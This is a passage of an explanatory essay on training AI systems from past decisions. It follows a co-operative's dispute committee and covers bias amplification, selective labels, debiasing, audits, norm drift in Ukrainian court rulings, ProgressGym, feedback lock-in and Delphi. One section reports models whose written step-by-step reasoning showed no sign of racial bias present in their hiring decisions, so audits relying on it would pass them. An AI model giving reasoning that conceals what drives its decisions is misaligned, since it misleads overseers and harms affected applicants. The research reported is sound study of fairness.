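This amplification happens when the program has to give a single verdict, the two groups' rates fall on opposite sides of 50%, and the other facts do not settle the case. If the deciders had granted 75% of group A's requests and 65% of group B's, the same program would grant everything and the gap would vanish. Other facts usually settle many cases. Suppose they settle 80% of requests, in the same way for both groups, and the 55% and 45% rates apply only to the remaining borderline cases, which equally competent deciders sometimes grant and sometimes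 refuse. The overall gap in the record is then 2 points, and the program widens it to 20. Amplification is a particular concern for records of disputes, because the disputes that reach a ruling may be disproportionately close ones.

Fine-tuning by itself reproduces the gap without widening it. For group A, training pushes the model towards the probability *p* that minimises −0.55 ln *p* − 0.45 ln(1 − *p*), which is *p* = 0.55. A model that has learned this well still has a ten-point gap in its probabilities. The gap widens when someone turns the probabilities into verdicts by always taking the more likely answer, which is a common way to run a language model. The co-operative could avoid this by showing the committee the figure of 55% and letting its members decide, or by drawing lots at those odds. Lots would sometimes give two identical requests different answers, which many residents would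 find unfair. Preserving the probabilities stops the gap from growing but does not remove the original ten points.

Amplification also occurs with real records, though not necessarily in the same way. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a study of American mortgage applications, in which Black applicants were less likely to get approval. Common AI models trained on the lenders' decisions learned the racial bias along with the approval criteria, then added more bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that language models generally exaggerate the biases of their training data. It also warns of a feedback loop. In hiring experiments, people who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and decisions like theirs can end up in the next model's training data. Likewise, if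 the committee follows the system's advice on the camera, its ruling will be added to the 200 already in the record.

When the past cases are in the model's input, the skew seems to pass through more gradually. *BiasICL* (2025) gave models labelled medical images and varied how many of the labels were positive, such as "malignant". The models' positive predictions mostly rose nearly linearly with the share of positive examples. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) found the same pattern when models were given between 20 and 80 records of people and then generated new ones. The skew carried over more strongly when the models were given more records, so retrieving more cases would not necessarily dilute a bias they all share. These findings are compatible with sharp jumps in individual cases, since different cases can cross the 50% threshold at different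 points while the total rises smoothly.

### Whose judgments a dataset contains

Some systems learn from large collections of moral judgments that researchers gathered online, rather than from an institution's rulings. In these collections, a biased sample can mean that the judges, as well as the cases, come from a narrow group. One collection, Social Chemistry 101, has 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday conduct. Its sources include the advice column Dear Abby and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that everyone who labelled the rules lived in the United States, and that most rules have a label from only one person.

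Having only one label per rule matters more because people often disagree about the labels. Galarnyk and colleagues examined 400 of the rules, each labeled by 50 people who estimated how many others would agree with it. The agreement between their labels was −0.032, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A different person might therefore easily have given a rule a different label, and a system trained on the full collection cannot learn this from the labels.

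The researchers also asked 11 language models the same question and compared each model's answers with the most common answer in each demographic group. Nine models came closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people aged 30 to 39. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that the models favour the views of younger and wealthier people. The evidence is more consistent for age than for wealth, since three of the models came closest to people earning under $30,000. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and only 100 people supplied the labels, so some groups were presumably small. Still, the public version of the dataset does not include the labellers' ages or incomes, which the researchers had to request from its creators, so a developer who only downloads it cannot check whose norms the system will learn.

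### Learning from what happened afterwards

Instead of using the decision itself as the label, a developer can use what happened afterwards, such as whether a borrower repaid or a defendant came back to court. The model is then no longer trained to reproduce the decider's prejudices, but the data have a new gap. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, because the decider determined which outcomes could be observed.

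The gap can mislead a model in either direction. Imagine a judge who releases young men only when their families come to court to support them, and nearly all of them return for their hearings. A model trained on age and criminal charge, but not on whether the family came, will predict that young men in general are likely to return, and will recommend releasing those whose families stayed at home. If another judge never releases anyone from a certain district, no result can ever show that the judge was wrong about them.

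Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it has too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that such standard corrections often fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything the decider knew. If no defendant from the district was ever released, the sample contains nobody to give more weight to. The researchers suggest that where experts consistently make the same decision, a model might learn from that decision instead of the missing result. This helps if the experts were right, but it again assumes that past deciders applied acceptable norms.

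A bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) is nevertheless the best reply to the worry about inherited bias. It used more than 750,000 cases from New York City, and judges had released the defendant in about three-quarters of them. The researchers trained a model to predict which released defendants would fail to appear in court, using each defendant's current charge, criminal history and age, but not race. They then tested it on cases that were not used in training.

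The researchers got around the missing results by comparing judges who see similar defendants but differ in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose results are all known. The model picks the ten riskiest of them to keep in jail, and the researchers compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the model's 80 miss their hearings, the model has chosen better than the strict judge did, and the researchers have not had to guess how any jailed defendant would have behaved.

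The judges made large mistakes. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear in court. In a simulation, following the model's ranking cut failures to appear by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to about 42% without more failures to appear. The model could do this while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. The 25% and 42% figures depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and no court was using the model to decide real cases.

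The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, has since described the courts as inconsistent as well as mistaken. Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge varies from day to day. This suggests that learning from decisions alone could have a more modest benefit, since a model trained on the choices of many judges would tend to average out one judge's day-to-day variation, though it would keep any prejudice that most of them shared.

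The bail study shows that a model can improve on past deciders when people agree on what counts as success and can observe it later. Even in bail cases people don't fully agree, because a judge may care about more than whether the defendant returns to court. The co-operative has much less to learn from. After allowing a doorbell camera, it could count stolen parcels and complaints from neighbours across the landing, but neither count would settle how much filming is acceptable to save a given number of parcels. So the study gives good reason to learn from results where they exist, but little reason to learn from rulings.

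### Attempts to remove the bias

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be fair, but this is unreliable. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested language models on economic guidance for people in India, with and without a sentence asking for a fair and unbiased response. The sentence reduced demographic disparities in salary estimates for many of the models, but increased them for one, GLM 5.1, in both English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reports worse results with Gemma, an open model from Google that favoured applicants with White names. In hiring decisions, two of the fairness instructions more than doubled the measured bias, and several others led the model to reject everyone, which treated applicants equally but made the decisions useless.

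Those models acquired their bias in training, whereas the co-operative is worried about bias in the cases it supplies. The two kinds of bias can interact. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested models on a task about gender and occupations, with up to 100 worked examples in the input. Examples that matched the stereotypes made the answers less fair, and a large set that contradicted them produced the least bias. But the pattern of bias in one model, Llama 3 8B, still had a correlation of at least 0.90 with its pattern when it was given no examples. A corrected set of rulings might therefore reduce a model's bias without changing which groups it favours.

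Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, come closer to testing a biased record. They used 24,000 artificial job profiles, each with a score based on the candidate's competencies and field of work, and a second set of scores that penalized women. They trained scoring tools on the biased scores and tried two ways to keep the tools from learning the penalty. In the first, they found and deleted words in the candidates' biographies that influenced the score only because they hinted at gender, then retrained the tool. In the second, they added a program that tried to guess each candidate's gender from the tool's internal numbers, and trained the tool to make guessing harder. Peña and colleagues report that removing gender information effectively prevented the tools from reproducing the bias.

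The result is promising, but the experiment was easier than the co-operative's problem because the researchers knew which bias the scores contained and had the unbiased scores to check against. The tools were also built on BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are very small by current standards. Larger models have more background knowledge for inferring gender from indirect clues, so deleting words may work less well with them.

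Correcting the data before training also seems to help. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), models fine-tuned on the full training data did significantly better than models given only a few examples in their input in 72.2% of fairness comparisons. Treating the data to reduce bias before fine-tuning improved the results further.

Another method is to tell the model during training to follow the bias. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned a model to judge whether reviews were positive, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance happened to have higher ratings. Without any special instruction, the model learned to treat the mention of ambiance as a good sign. When the training examples came with an instruction to rely on that pattern, the model relied on it much less once the instruction was removed. The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. This probably works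 because the instruction already accounts for the pattern, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The committee could fine-tune its model with the note "This committee favours its former members" above every ruling, then leave the note out when the model decides new cases. The note would have to name the right bias, since instructions that mentioned an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

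*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a method for removing a bias without anyone having to name it. In one test, fine-tuning on financial advice from a right-leaning collection of Reddit posts had shifted a model's answers to the right on unrelated political topics. The method more than halved that shift while improving the financial advice. But removing patterns unrelated to the task requires defining the task to some degree. Leniency towards former committee members might look incidental to settling disputes, but a norm against the smell of spices would look like exactly what the model was supposed to learn.

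The same difficulty affects corrected labels. Someone who changes the students' fines to warnings can justify the change by pointing to how the committee treated other residents, but reversing the rulings on cooking smells requires a moral view that the record does not contain. The system's decisions may well improve, but the improvement would come from the person who made the corrections.

### Auditing a model instead of a person

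Advocates can reply that bias is at least easier to find in a model than in a person. An investigator can give a model the same application twice, changing only the name, and repeat this thousands of times, whereas a human selector would soon notice. Lowry and Macpherson write that people had long suspected discrimination in medicine, and that the St George's case proved it. The program helped provide that proof because its scoring method was written down.

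*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 language models using 24,024 paired job postings for each. The only model from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, in line with field experiments on human employers, but the direction of the bias reversed in later generations. Nobody could have tracked such a change so precisely in 14 human selectors. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) likewise found, across 29 models, an advantage for female and Black candidates, as well as a penalty for disabled candidates that an audit of race and gender alone would have missed. These effects were weak after the models' initial training and grew stronger with the later training that developers use to make models helpful and safe. A developer who removes all bias from the record may therefore still end up with a biased system.

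Audits can also give false reassurance. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), anti-bias instructions reduced measured bias to almost nothing in a simple hiring test. When the researchers added realistic details about the hiring company, racial differences of 6 to 9% appeared in three leading models of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the differences in one setting, but they returned when the researchers told the models to be highly selective. The written reasoning showed no sign of the bias, so an auditor who relied on it would have passed the models.

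Someone also has to carry out the audit. Many staff at St George's did not know what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report the bias. Missing such bias does more harm when many institutions rely on similar systems. As *Monocultural Biases* (2026) points out, discrimination by human employers varied greatly between firms, so an applicant unfairly rejected by one firm might succeed at another. If the firms all use models with the same biases, they may all reject the same people.

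Changing the names on an application reveals biased decisions, but it is much less useful against the other two faults. A system that has learned the committee's norm about cooking smells will give the same answer whatever name is on the complaint, because it applies that norm to everyone who fries spices. Changing names also won't uncover the missing complaints of night porters who cannot sleep through the drilling.

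## Norms that have changed since the decisions were made

A record can be free of bias and still be out of date. Suppose the co-operative's committee used to dismiss every complaint about cigarette smoke drifting between balconies. Few residents objected at the time, even among those who lived next to smokers. Today most residents would want the committee to uphold such complaints. The third premise, that the norms in the record are still acceptable, is false for those rulings.

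The usual warning sign of outdated norms is that a system trained on old rulings agrees less often with new ones. But agreement can fall for four reasons, two of them unrelated to outdated norms.

The wording of the cases may have changed. The clerk once wrote "hi-fi" and now writes "Bluetooth speaker", and a system may fail to connect the two even though a ruling about one is a good guide to the other. The mix of cases may also have changed. A system might match the committee in 90% of noise disputes and 60% of pet disputes. If noise disputes make up 80% of the caseload and pet disputes the rest, its agreement score is 84%. If those shares are later reversed, the score drops to 66%, even though the old rulings are as good a guide as before.

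If a new statute requires consent before anyone films a shared landing, an earlier ruling that allowed a camera may have been correct at the time but be wrong to follow now. A change in the norm itself, as with the smoke, has the same effect. Only these two changes, in the law and in the norm, make old decisions wrong guides. Rewriting old files in current language deals with outdated wording, and collecting more pet cases helps when there are too few, so neither problem requires the committee to discard old decisions.

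A changed norm is harder to trace than a new statute, because it usually has no date or text that someone could use to mark the rulings it affects. The committee could look for changed norms by asking its present members to decide 40 old cases again with the outcomes hidden. It should include 40 cases from last year, because members sometimes decide a borderline case differently on a different day. If they reverse ten of the old rulings and four of the recent ones, changed norms may account for about six of the ten.

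### Eighteen years of Ukrainian court decisions

*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) measures this kind of decline in the most detail, using about 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from Ukraine. Ovcharov divided the decisions into three periods: before the war (2008–2013), from the annexation of Crimea to the eve of the full-scale invasion (2014–2021), and since the invasion (2022–2026). He then trained small language models to read the facts of a case and predict whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it.

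The F1 scores below are for XLM-R Base, a multilingual model with 278 million parameters. F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of an outcome that were right with the share of that outcome's instances that it found, and is averaged here over the three outcomes. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing would get about 33.

| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
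|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The model trained on pre-war decisions lost about 20 points when it moved from its own period to the latest one. It is tempting to blame the whole loss on old training, but the model trained on 2022–2026 scored only 60.3 on its own period. So the later cases are harder to predict even with up-to-date training, which explains about 7 of the 20 points. Old training accounts for the other 13. (Elsewhere the paper gives 59.1 instead of 60.3, without explaining the difference, which would make it 12.)

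The loss looks sudden rather than gradual. Training on decisions from 2014–2021, right up to the invasion, gave a score of 48.4 on the latest cases, hardly better than training on decisions from a decade earlier. Predictions of dismissed claims worsened most, and Ovcharov attributes this to new grounds for dismissal under martial law, which would be a change in the law.

In the bottom row of the table, the model trained on the newest decisions did at least as well on the oldest cases as the model trained on those cases. If Ukrainian courts had reversed their position on many kinds of claim, a model trained on the new position should have got the old cases wrong. Ovcharov attributes the result to legal language being additive, meaning that new statutes and concepts join the old ones and seldom replace them. On that reading, the pre-war model failed mostly because later cases involved statutes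 and concepts absent from its training data, not because the courts had changed their position.

However, the study does not measure norms directly, and its design would hide some changes in them. If judges had become harsher, the clearest sign would have been a rising share of dismissals. The sample for the two later periods contains equal numbers of each outcome, so it would not show such a rise.

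There are also reasons to doubt how far the language models' scores reflect understanding. A much simpler method, which only counts words and gives more weight to the distinctive ones, scored 86.5, 83.7 and 69.3 on the three periods when trained on each period. Ovcharov points out that the simple method uses the whole text, whereas his language models processed only 512 word fragments and split Ukrainian legal terms into several fragments. He adds that the word counts may pick up phrases that state the outcome. If so, these scores partly measure how judges phrase their documents. A program also extracted the outcomes by searching for set phrases, and its errors could differ between periods. But the simple method is also affected by changes over time, since in Ovcharov's earlier work its score fell by 27.9 points between the first period and the last.

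Retraining helped considerably. When Ovcharov trained XLM-R Base on the three periods in date order, its score on 2022–2026 cases rose from 43.2 to 59.7, and its score on pre-war cases also rose. These figures average only two training runs. Training in reverse order, in a single run, lowered the model's score on the latest cases by 14.3 points. So old decisions do little harm if the model is trained on newer ones afterwards, though they didn't help much here, because a model trained only on 2022–2026 did about as well on those cases.

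Search programs have a similar problem. *ECtHR-PCR* found that programs trained to find relevant judgments of the European Court of Human Rights deteriorated more between 2018 and 2022 than a plain keyword search did. The researchers attribute this to the growing number of judgments that the programs had not seen in training. The co-operative's retrieval system could therefore get worse each year even if the building's norms stayed the same.

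### How far back to look

Using only recent rulings can reduce the effect of drifting norms, but a small number of rulings gives an unreliable picture. The committee has to balance these two problems.

Suppose it decides 50 complaints of a certain kind every year. It upholds about half of them, and the share is rising by 2 percentage points a year because residents' views are changing. To estimate the current share, a system averages the last *k* years. The typical error, in percentage points, is

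error = √( *p*(100 − *p*) / (*nk*) + (*dk*/2)² )

where *p* is the percentage upheld, *n* the number of cases a year and *d* the yearly drift in points. The first term is the effect of chance, which shrinks as the number of cases grows. The second is the effect of drift. Cases from the last *k* years are on average *k*/2 years old, so their average lags behind the present by *dk*/2 points. With these numbers the formula becomes √(50/*k* + *k*²).

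| Years averaged | Error from chance | Error from drift | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | 1 point | about 7 points |
| 3 | 4.1 points | 3 points | about 5 points |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 10 points | about 10 points |

The total error is less than the sum of the two errors because chance sometimes pushes the estimate the other way. The best choice is just under three years of rulings, and using ten years is worse than using one.

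When there are fewer rulings each year, the system needs to look further back. If the co-operative had made its 200 rulings over 20 years, at ten a year and with the same drift, the best period to use would be the last five years. The system would then use only 50 rulings and still be wrong by about 9 points, compared with about 20 points if it used all 200.

The calculation requires knowing how fast the norm is drifting, which is hard to know. With 50 cases a year, the committee would typically need about nine years of data to clearly distinguish a trend of 2 points a year from chance. It would also have to check that the share was rising because views had changed, not because residents were bringing stronger complaints. An average over any period is unsuitable when the change is sudden. After a new filming law, the committee should drop the rulings it affects, however recent they are.

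A cleverer option is to fit a straight line to all ten years and read off its value today. If the drift is steady, the error with 50 cases a year falls to about 4.5 points, slightly better than the best average. One could also extend the line to estimate what residents will think in five years. But if the change has already stopped, the line will still project it into the future.

### Learning from nine centuries of change

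In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried both following and predicting values on a much larger scale. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes, just as one trained on an earlier century's preferences might have entrenched slavery. They propose training systems on how values change.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022, including books, legal documents and letters. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained a small and a large version of Llama 3 on that century's texts. The resulting 18 models represent the people of each period. To compare values, the researchers asked a model thousands of questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews and summarised its answers as 19 numbers. They treated models with similar numbers as having similar values.

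To test whether a system can follow changing values, researchers move it through the centuries one at a time. At each step it learns which answers that century's model prefers, and the researchers measure how close its values come to that model's. In the prediction test, the system gets the same information but scores higher for resembling later centuries. The simplest method retrains the system on the current century's preferences. Other methods first extend the trend in each preference. For example, if a preference has just flipped, a straight-line projection makes the new preference stronger.

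The researchers combined these methods with two standard ways of training on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model to score answers, then trains the original model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a second model. The table shows the better result from two variants of each method.

| Method | Following, RLHF (out of 8) | Following, DPO (out of 8) | Predicting, RLHF (out of 45) | Predicting, DPO (out of 45) |
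|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the current century | 4.28 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| Extend the trend by one century | 6.24 | 6.95 | 27.16 | 31.33 |
| Extend a curved trend by two centuries | 6.75 | 6.68 | 29.49 | 30.07 |

A method that makes no predictions got the best prediction score. But extending the trend helped with RLHF, where the two-century method also beat plain retraining at following present norms. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it was simply more stable, since repeated training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions. They tested only the small models and describe the results as "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

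The historical models are also weak substitutes for historical people, as the researchers acknowledge. Nearly all the documents are in English. On some groups of questions, models from different centuries gave such similar answers that a system could score well without following much change. The thirteenth-century model's answer to a question about God and the king was that in many monarchies people often consider the king to be appointed by God. This sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject, which is unsurprising because the model was first trained on modern internet text. The researchers also had another language model clean the old texts and translate them into modern English, which removes much of the change in wording but may have altered some of the values.

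A deeper limitation is that a trend can only extend ideas people already have. Qiu and colleagues note that entirely new concepts seem to drive much of moral progress, and that their method has no clear way to produce one. If residents come to believe they have a right not to be subject to facial recognition, no trend in the committee's rulings on dogs and parties would have predicted that belief.

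The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) places ProgressGym in a growing body of work on systems that adapt as norms change. It also describes a method by Klassen and colleagues for assessing how satisfied each party is over a series of decisions, instead of one decision at a time. That could suit neighbours who will have disputes for years.

### Whether a trend is an improvement

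ProgressGym's prediction test measures progress by closeness to the values of later centuries, but later values are not necessarily better. English involvement in the Atlantic slave trade grew through much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and a system that extrapolated the trend at the time would have predicted further growth. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. This protects them from the charge of imposing their own values, but leaves them unable to tell progress from decline.

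The scoring partly accounts for moral setbacks, because a system that resembles a later century does not lose points for failing to resemble a worse one in between. The paper also cites historical research that finds long-run improvement, such as the abolition of slavery and the decline of inhumane punishments. But if the latest century in the data were a setback, the test would reward systems for matching it.

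A better reply is that a system fixed to today's norms also relies on an assumption, which is that those norms are right. People in most earlier centuries would have been badly mistaken to assume this about their own norms. This is a good reason to build systems that can change, but it does not show that they should change in whatever direction past decisions point.

The answer depends largely on why the norm changed. If the co-operative's residents turned against balcony smoking because they learned what second-hand smoke does to children's lungs, the new norm is better informed than the old one. If the rent went up and the smokers moved out, the change shows only who lives there now. The recorded outcomes would look the same in both cases, so the committee's written reasons matter, where it gave any.

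None of this need trouble an advocate who wants only agreement or acceptance, since recent rulings are reasonable evidence of what people think now.

### Overruling

A court with the authority to overrule a precedent can do so without waiting for a trend, by declaring that the precedent was wrong or no longer holds. The precedent then no longer governs any cases. Overruling is a stronger step than distinguishing, in which a court declines to follow a precedent because the new case differs from it in a way that matters, but leaves the precedent in force for the cases it fits.

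Machine learning has no direct equivalent of overruling, according to Markou (2026) in *Engineered Autopoiesis*. He quotes Reuben Binns, who writes that in machine learning "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". Suppose the co-operative's record contains 20 rulings that dismiss complaints about balcony smoke, and the committee then upholds one and announces that it will uphold such complaints from now on. A new committee member who read the announcement would know that the next complaint should succeed. A model fine-tuned on all 21 outcomes, with nothing else to tell the cases apart, would give that complaint about a 5% chance of success. If one such complaint arose each year and the committee upheld them all, it would take about two decades for the model to predict that success was more likely than failure.

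Retrieval may do no better without intervention, because a search for similar cases will mostly return the 20 dismissals. But it is easier to fix, because someone can delete the old rulings or mark them as overruled, and a language model that receives the announcement can in principle apply it immediately. With fine-tuning, the committee could change the old labels and train the model again. So Binns's point applies much less to a system that can read an instruction about which outcomes to disregard than to one that gives every past outcome equal weight.

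Somebody still has to decide how far the overruling extends. If the committee once allowed balcony barbecues because it allowed balcony smoking, the barbecue ruling may no longer hold either. Courts often leave such questions open for years, or gradually weaken a precedent without saying that they have abandoned it. *ECtHR-PCR* lists overruling and changing social values among the unsolved problems for case-law search systems.

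Markou also doubts that a system trained to predict rulings could be the first to depart from one. *The Legal Singularity* (2023), by Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie, argues that computation could eventually resolve practically any legal question immediately and justly. It cites models that predict the outcomes of certain American tax cases with more than 90% accuracy. Markou replies that such models capture how courts correct errors in the light of past decisions, but not how a court breaks with precedent by extending legal language to new facts. This seems right for the smoke complaints, because until the committee changed its mind, the prediction most likely to be accurate was another dismissal.

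### Systems that learn from their own rulings

A system that learns from past decisions might also stop norms from changing. Suppose residents now want 70% of a certain kind of complaint upheld, but only 50% were upheld in the past. If the system drafts rulings at the past rate and the committee signs them all, the rate stays at 50%, and the growing record looks like ever stronger evidence for the old norm. Even if the committee decides one case in five itself and upholds 70% of those, only 54% of new complaints are upheld overall. Using only recent rulings no longer helps much, because most of them copy the old ones.

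Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a similar loop between chatbots and their users. (Qiu also led the ProgressGym project.) In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes their own noisy measurements, and the AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

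With *N* − 1 people, the group is certain never to settle on the truth if

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

where *λ*₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's stated belief and *λ*₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. In a building of 40 residents, equal weights of only about 0.16 would be enough to lock in an error.

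The result depends on people never noticing the double counting or talking to each other. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows, so a large group does not automatically satisfy the condition. The model also has a fixed correct answer that everyone is trying to find. There may be no such answer about balcony smoke, where the worry is that the system will hold back a change in what people want.

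Their simulation comes closer to a dispute about values. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with differing opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised all their opinions. On all four topics the group ended up clustered near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about residents of a real building because the participants were copies of one small model following instructions about how much to trust the authority.

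The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of messages from about 167,000 users of a website that offered access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the messages, then checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a new version of a model. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Other influences usually change gradually, so a sudden change on exactly those dates suggests that the new versions contributed to it.

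Other results from the same data are less favourable to the hypothesis. Over the whole year, the variety of value-related concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active users and controlled for other influences, all six estimates pointed towards less variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers say they do not know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. What people ask a chatbot about is also an imperfect guide to what they believe. The data come from chatbot users, so they do not show what happens when an institution trains a system on its own rulings.

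Models may be growing more alike. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that successive GPT models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, converged on an increasingly compact set of values. It also finds that later training to shape a model's behaviour can redirect those values, so convergence does not make them permanent.

ProgressGym also tests the feedback loop, in which the AI's answers help to train the models that stand in for people in each century. With DPO, predicting preferences by extending the trend two centuries scored 38.96 out of 45, compared with 36.65 for retraining on current preferences. But retraining on current preferences with RLHF scored 38.65, so the test gives little reason to think that prediction solves the problem.

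Human precedent can also hold norms back. A committee that always follows its earlier rulings will keep dismissing smoke complaints even without an AI system. But its members hear the complaints, live in the building and can lose an election, and any of these may eventually change their minds. A committee that signs whatever the system drafts loses much of this pressure to reconsider.

The co-operative could label every ruling the system drafted and leave those rulings out of later training. It could also have the committee decide a random fifth of disputes without seeing a draft, which would give it fresh evidence of its norms. At ten disputes a year, though, this would produce 20 such rulings in ten years, enough to estimate the committee's current approval rate to within about 10 points.

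## Cases unlike those in the record

Even if the committee's norms are fair and up to date, the system still has to apply them to disputes the committee never saw. The argument's fourth premise is that the system can do this. The difficulty depends on what is new about the dispute.

Sometimes a case is only a *new combination of known features*. The committee has ruled on dogs, on noise at night and on residents who fear for their safety, but perhaps never on a frightened resident's dog that barks at night. Most future disputes will be new in this sense, since 200 rulings cover fewer than a fifth of the 1,024 cases possible with the clerk's ten yes/no features. But 200 randomly chosen cases will almost certainly include every combination of any three features, and about 96% of the combinations of any six. So if the committee's norms depend on only a few features at a time, the record probably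 contains the combination that matters.

A *new feature* is harder to deal with. If the clerk adds an eleventh question, "Does anyone film a neighbour?", the answer is "no" for all 200 rulings. Suppose a simple program scores each case by adding up the weights of the features present. Training on these rulings corrects a weight only through cases that have the feature, so the weight for filming stays where it started. A language model is more complicated, but how it treats filming will also depend mostly on its initial training.

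A *new kind of dispute* raises a question that no past ruling addressed. For example, two households might both claim the only storage room on the ground floor. Neither is disturbing the other, and "allow" and "refuse" no longer describe the possible outcomes.

The doorbell camera brings in a new feature, but whether it also starts a new kind of dispute depends on how the committee describes it. The committee could treat filming as another way residents annoy their neighbours, or treat this as its first case about privacy. The privacy description seems better, because a camera can intrude on a family that never notices it, while noise has to be heard to disturb anyone. The clerk's original ten questions would not cover this kind of intrusion, so a silent device that protects a worried resident would look like one of the easiest cases to allow.

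### Random splits and held-out topics

A tester who calculates an agreement score usually picks the held-back rulings at random, perhaps 40 of the 200. The training set then contains dozens of dog disputes like the ones in the test. A score of 90% shows that the system can handle more disputes from the same mix. It doesn't measure how well the system handles disputes about cameras, because the record has no camera disputes to test it on.

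The tester could instead hold out a whole topic, training the system on the noise rulings and testing it on the pet rulings. This tests whether what it learned about noise carries over to pets. A low score might mean the system generalises badly, or that the committee follows different norms for pets. A second system, trained on some of the pet rulings and tested on the rest, shows what score is achievable. If the second system scores 85% and the first scores 60%, the 25-point gap reflects what the first could not learn about pets from the noise rulings.

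Holding out a community answers a different question. A system trained on other buildings' rulings and tested on this one's shows how far the buildings share norms, which matters to a committee that wants to buy a ready-made system. (Holding out the most recent years does the same for norms that drift.)

The co-operative would learn little from either test. With two topics, it can hold one out in only two ways, however many rulings each contains. Pets also resemble noise more than cameras do, since many complaints about dogs are about barking.

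### Delphi

Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a prominent attempt to teach a model moral judgment from recorded decisions. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), along with a public website that received over four million queries. They fine-tuned a model with 11 billion parameters on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*). The judges were mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Most of the judgments come from Social Chemistry 101, the collection in which a single person labelled most of the rules.

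On items held back from the bank, Delphi matched the crowd's label 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which was given none of the judgments. The older GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with examples in its input. Learning from past decisions clearly helped, though some of GPT-3's gain may have come from seeing what form the answers should take.

But the test items came from the same bank as the training data, so most of them were familiar. Training on 0.1% of the bank, or about 1,700 judgments, produced a score of 86.9%, and the rest added only about six points. The bank is also less varied than its size suggests, because the researchers multiplied its entries by negating statements, turning them into questions and varying the punctuation. When a record contains such variants, a tester has to keep all versions of a judgment together, in either the training set or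 the test set. Otherwise the system has in effect already seen some of the test cases.

A more demanding test used 259 situations that the researchers wrote by adding context to simple actions. Delphi classified "killing a bear" as wrong, but as "okay" when the purpose was to save a child and "wrong" when it was to please a child. Whenever added context shifted people's judgments, Delphi's answers shifted in the same direction, and they matched the size of the shift in 74.5% of cases. The situations were mostly new combinations of familiar features.

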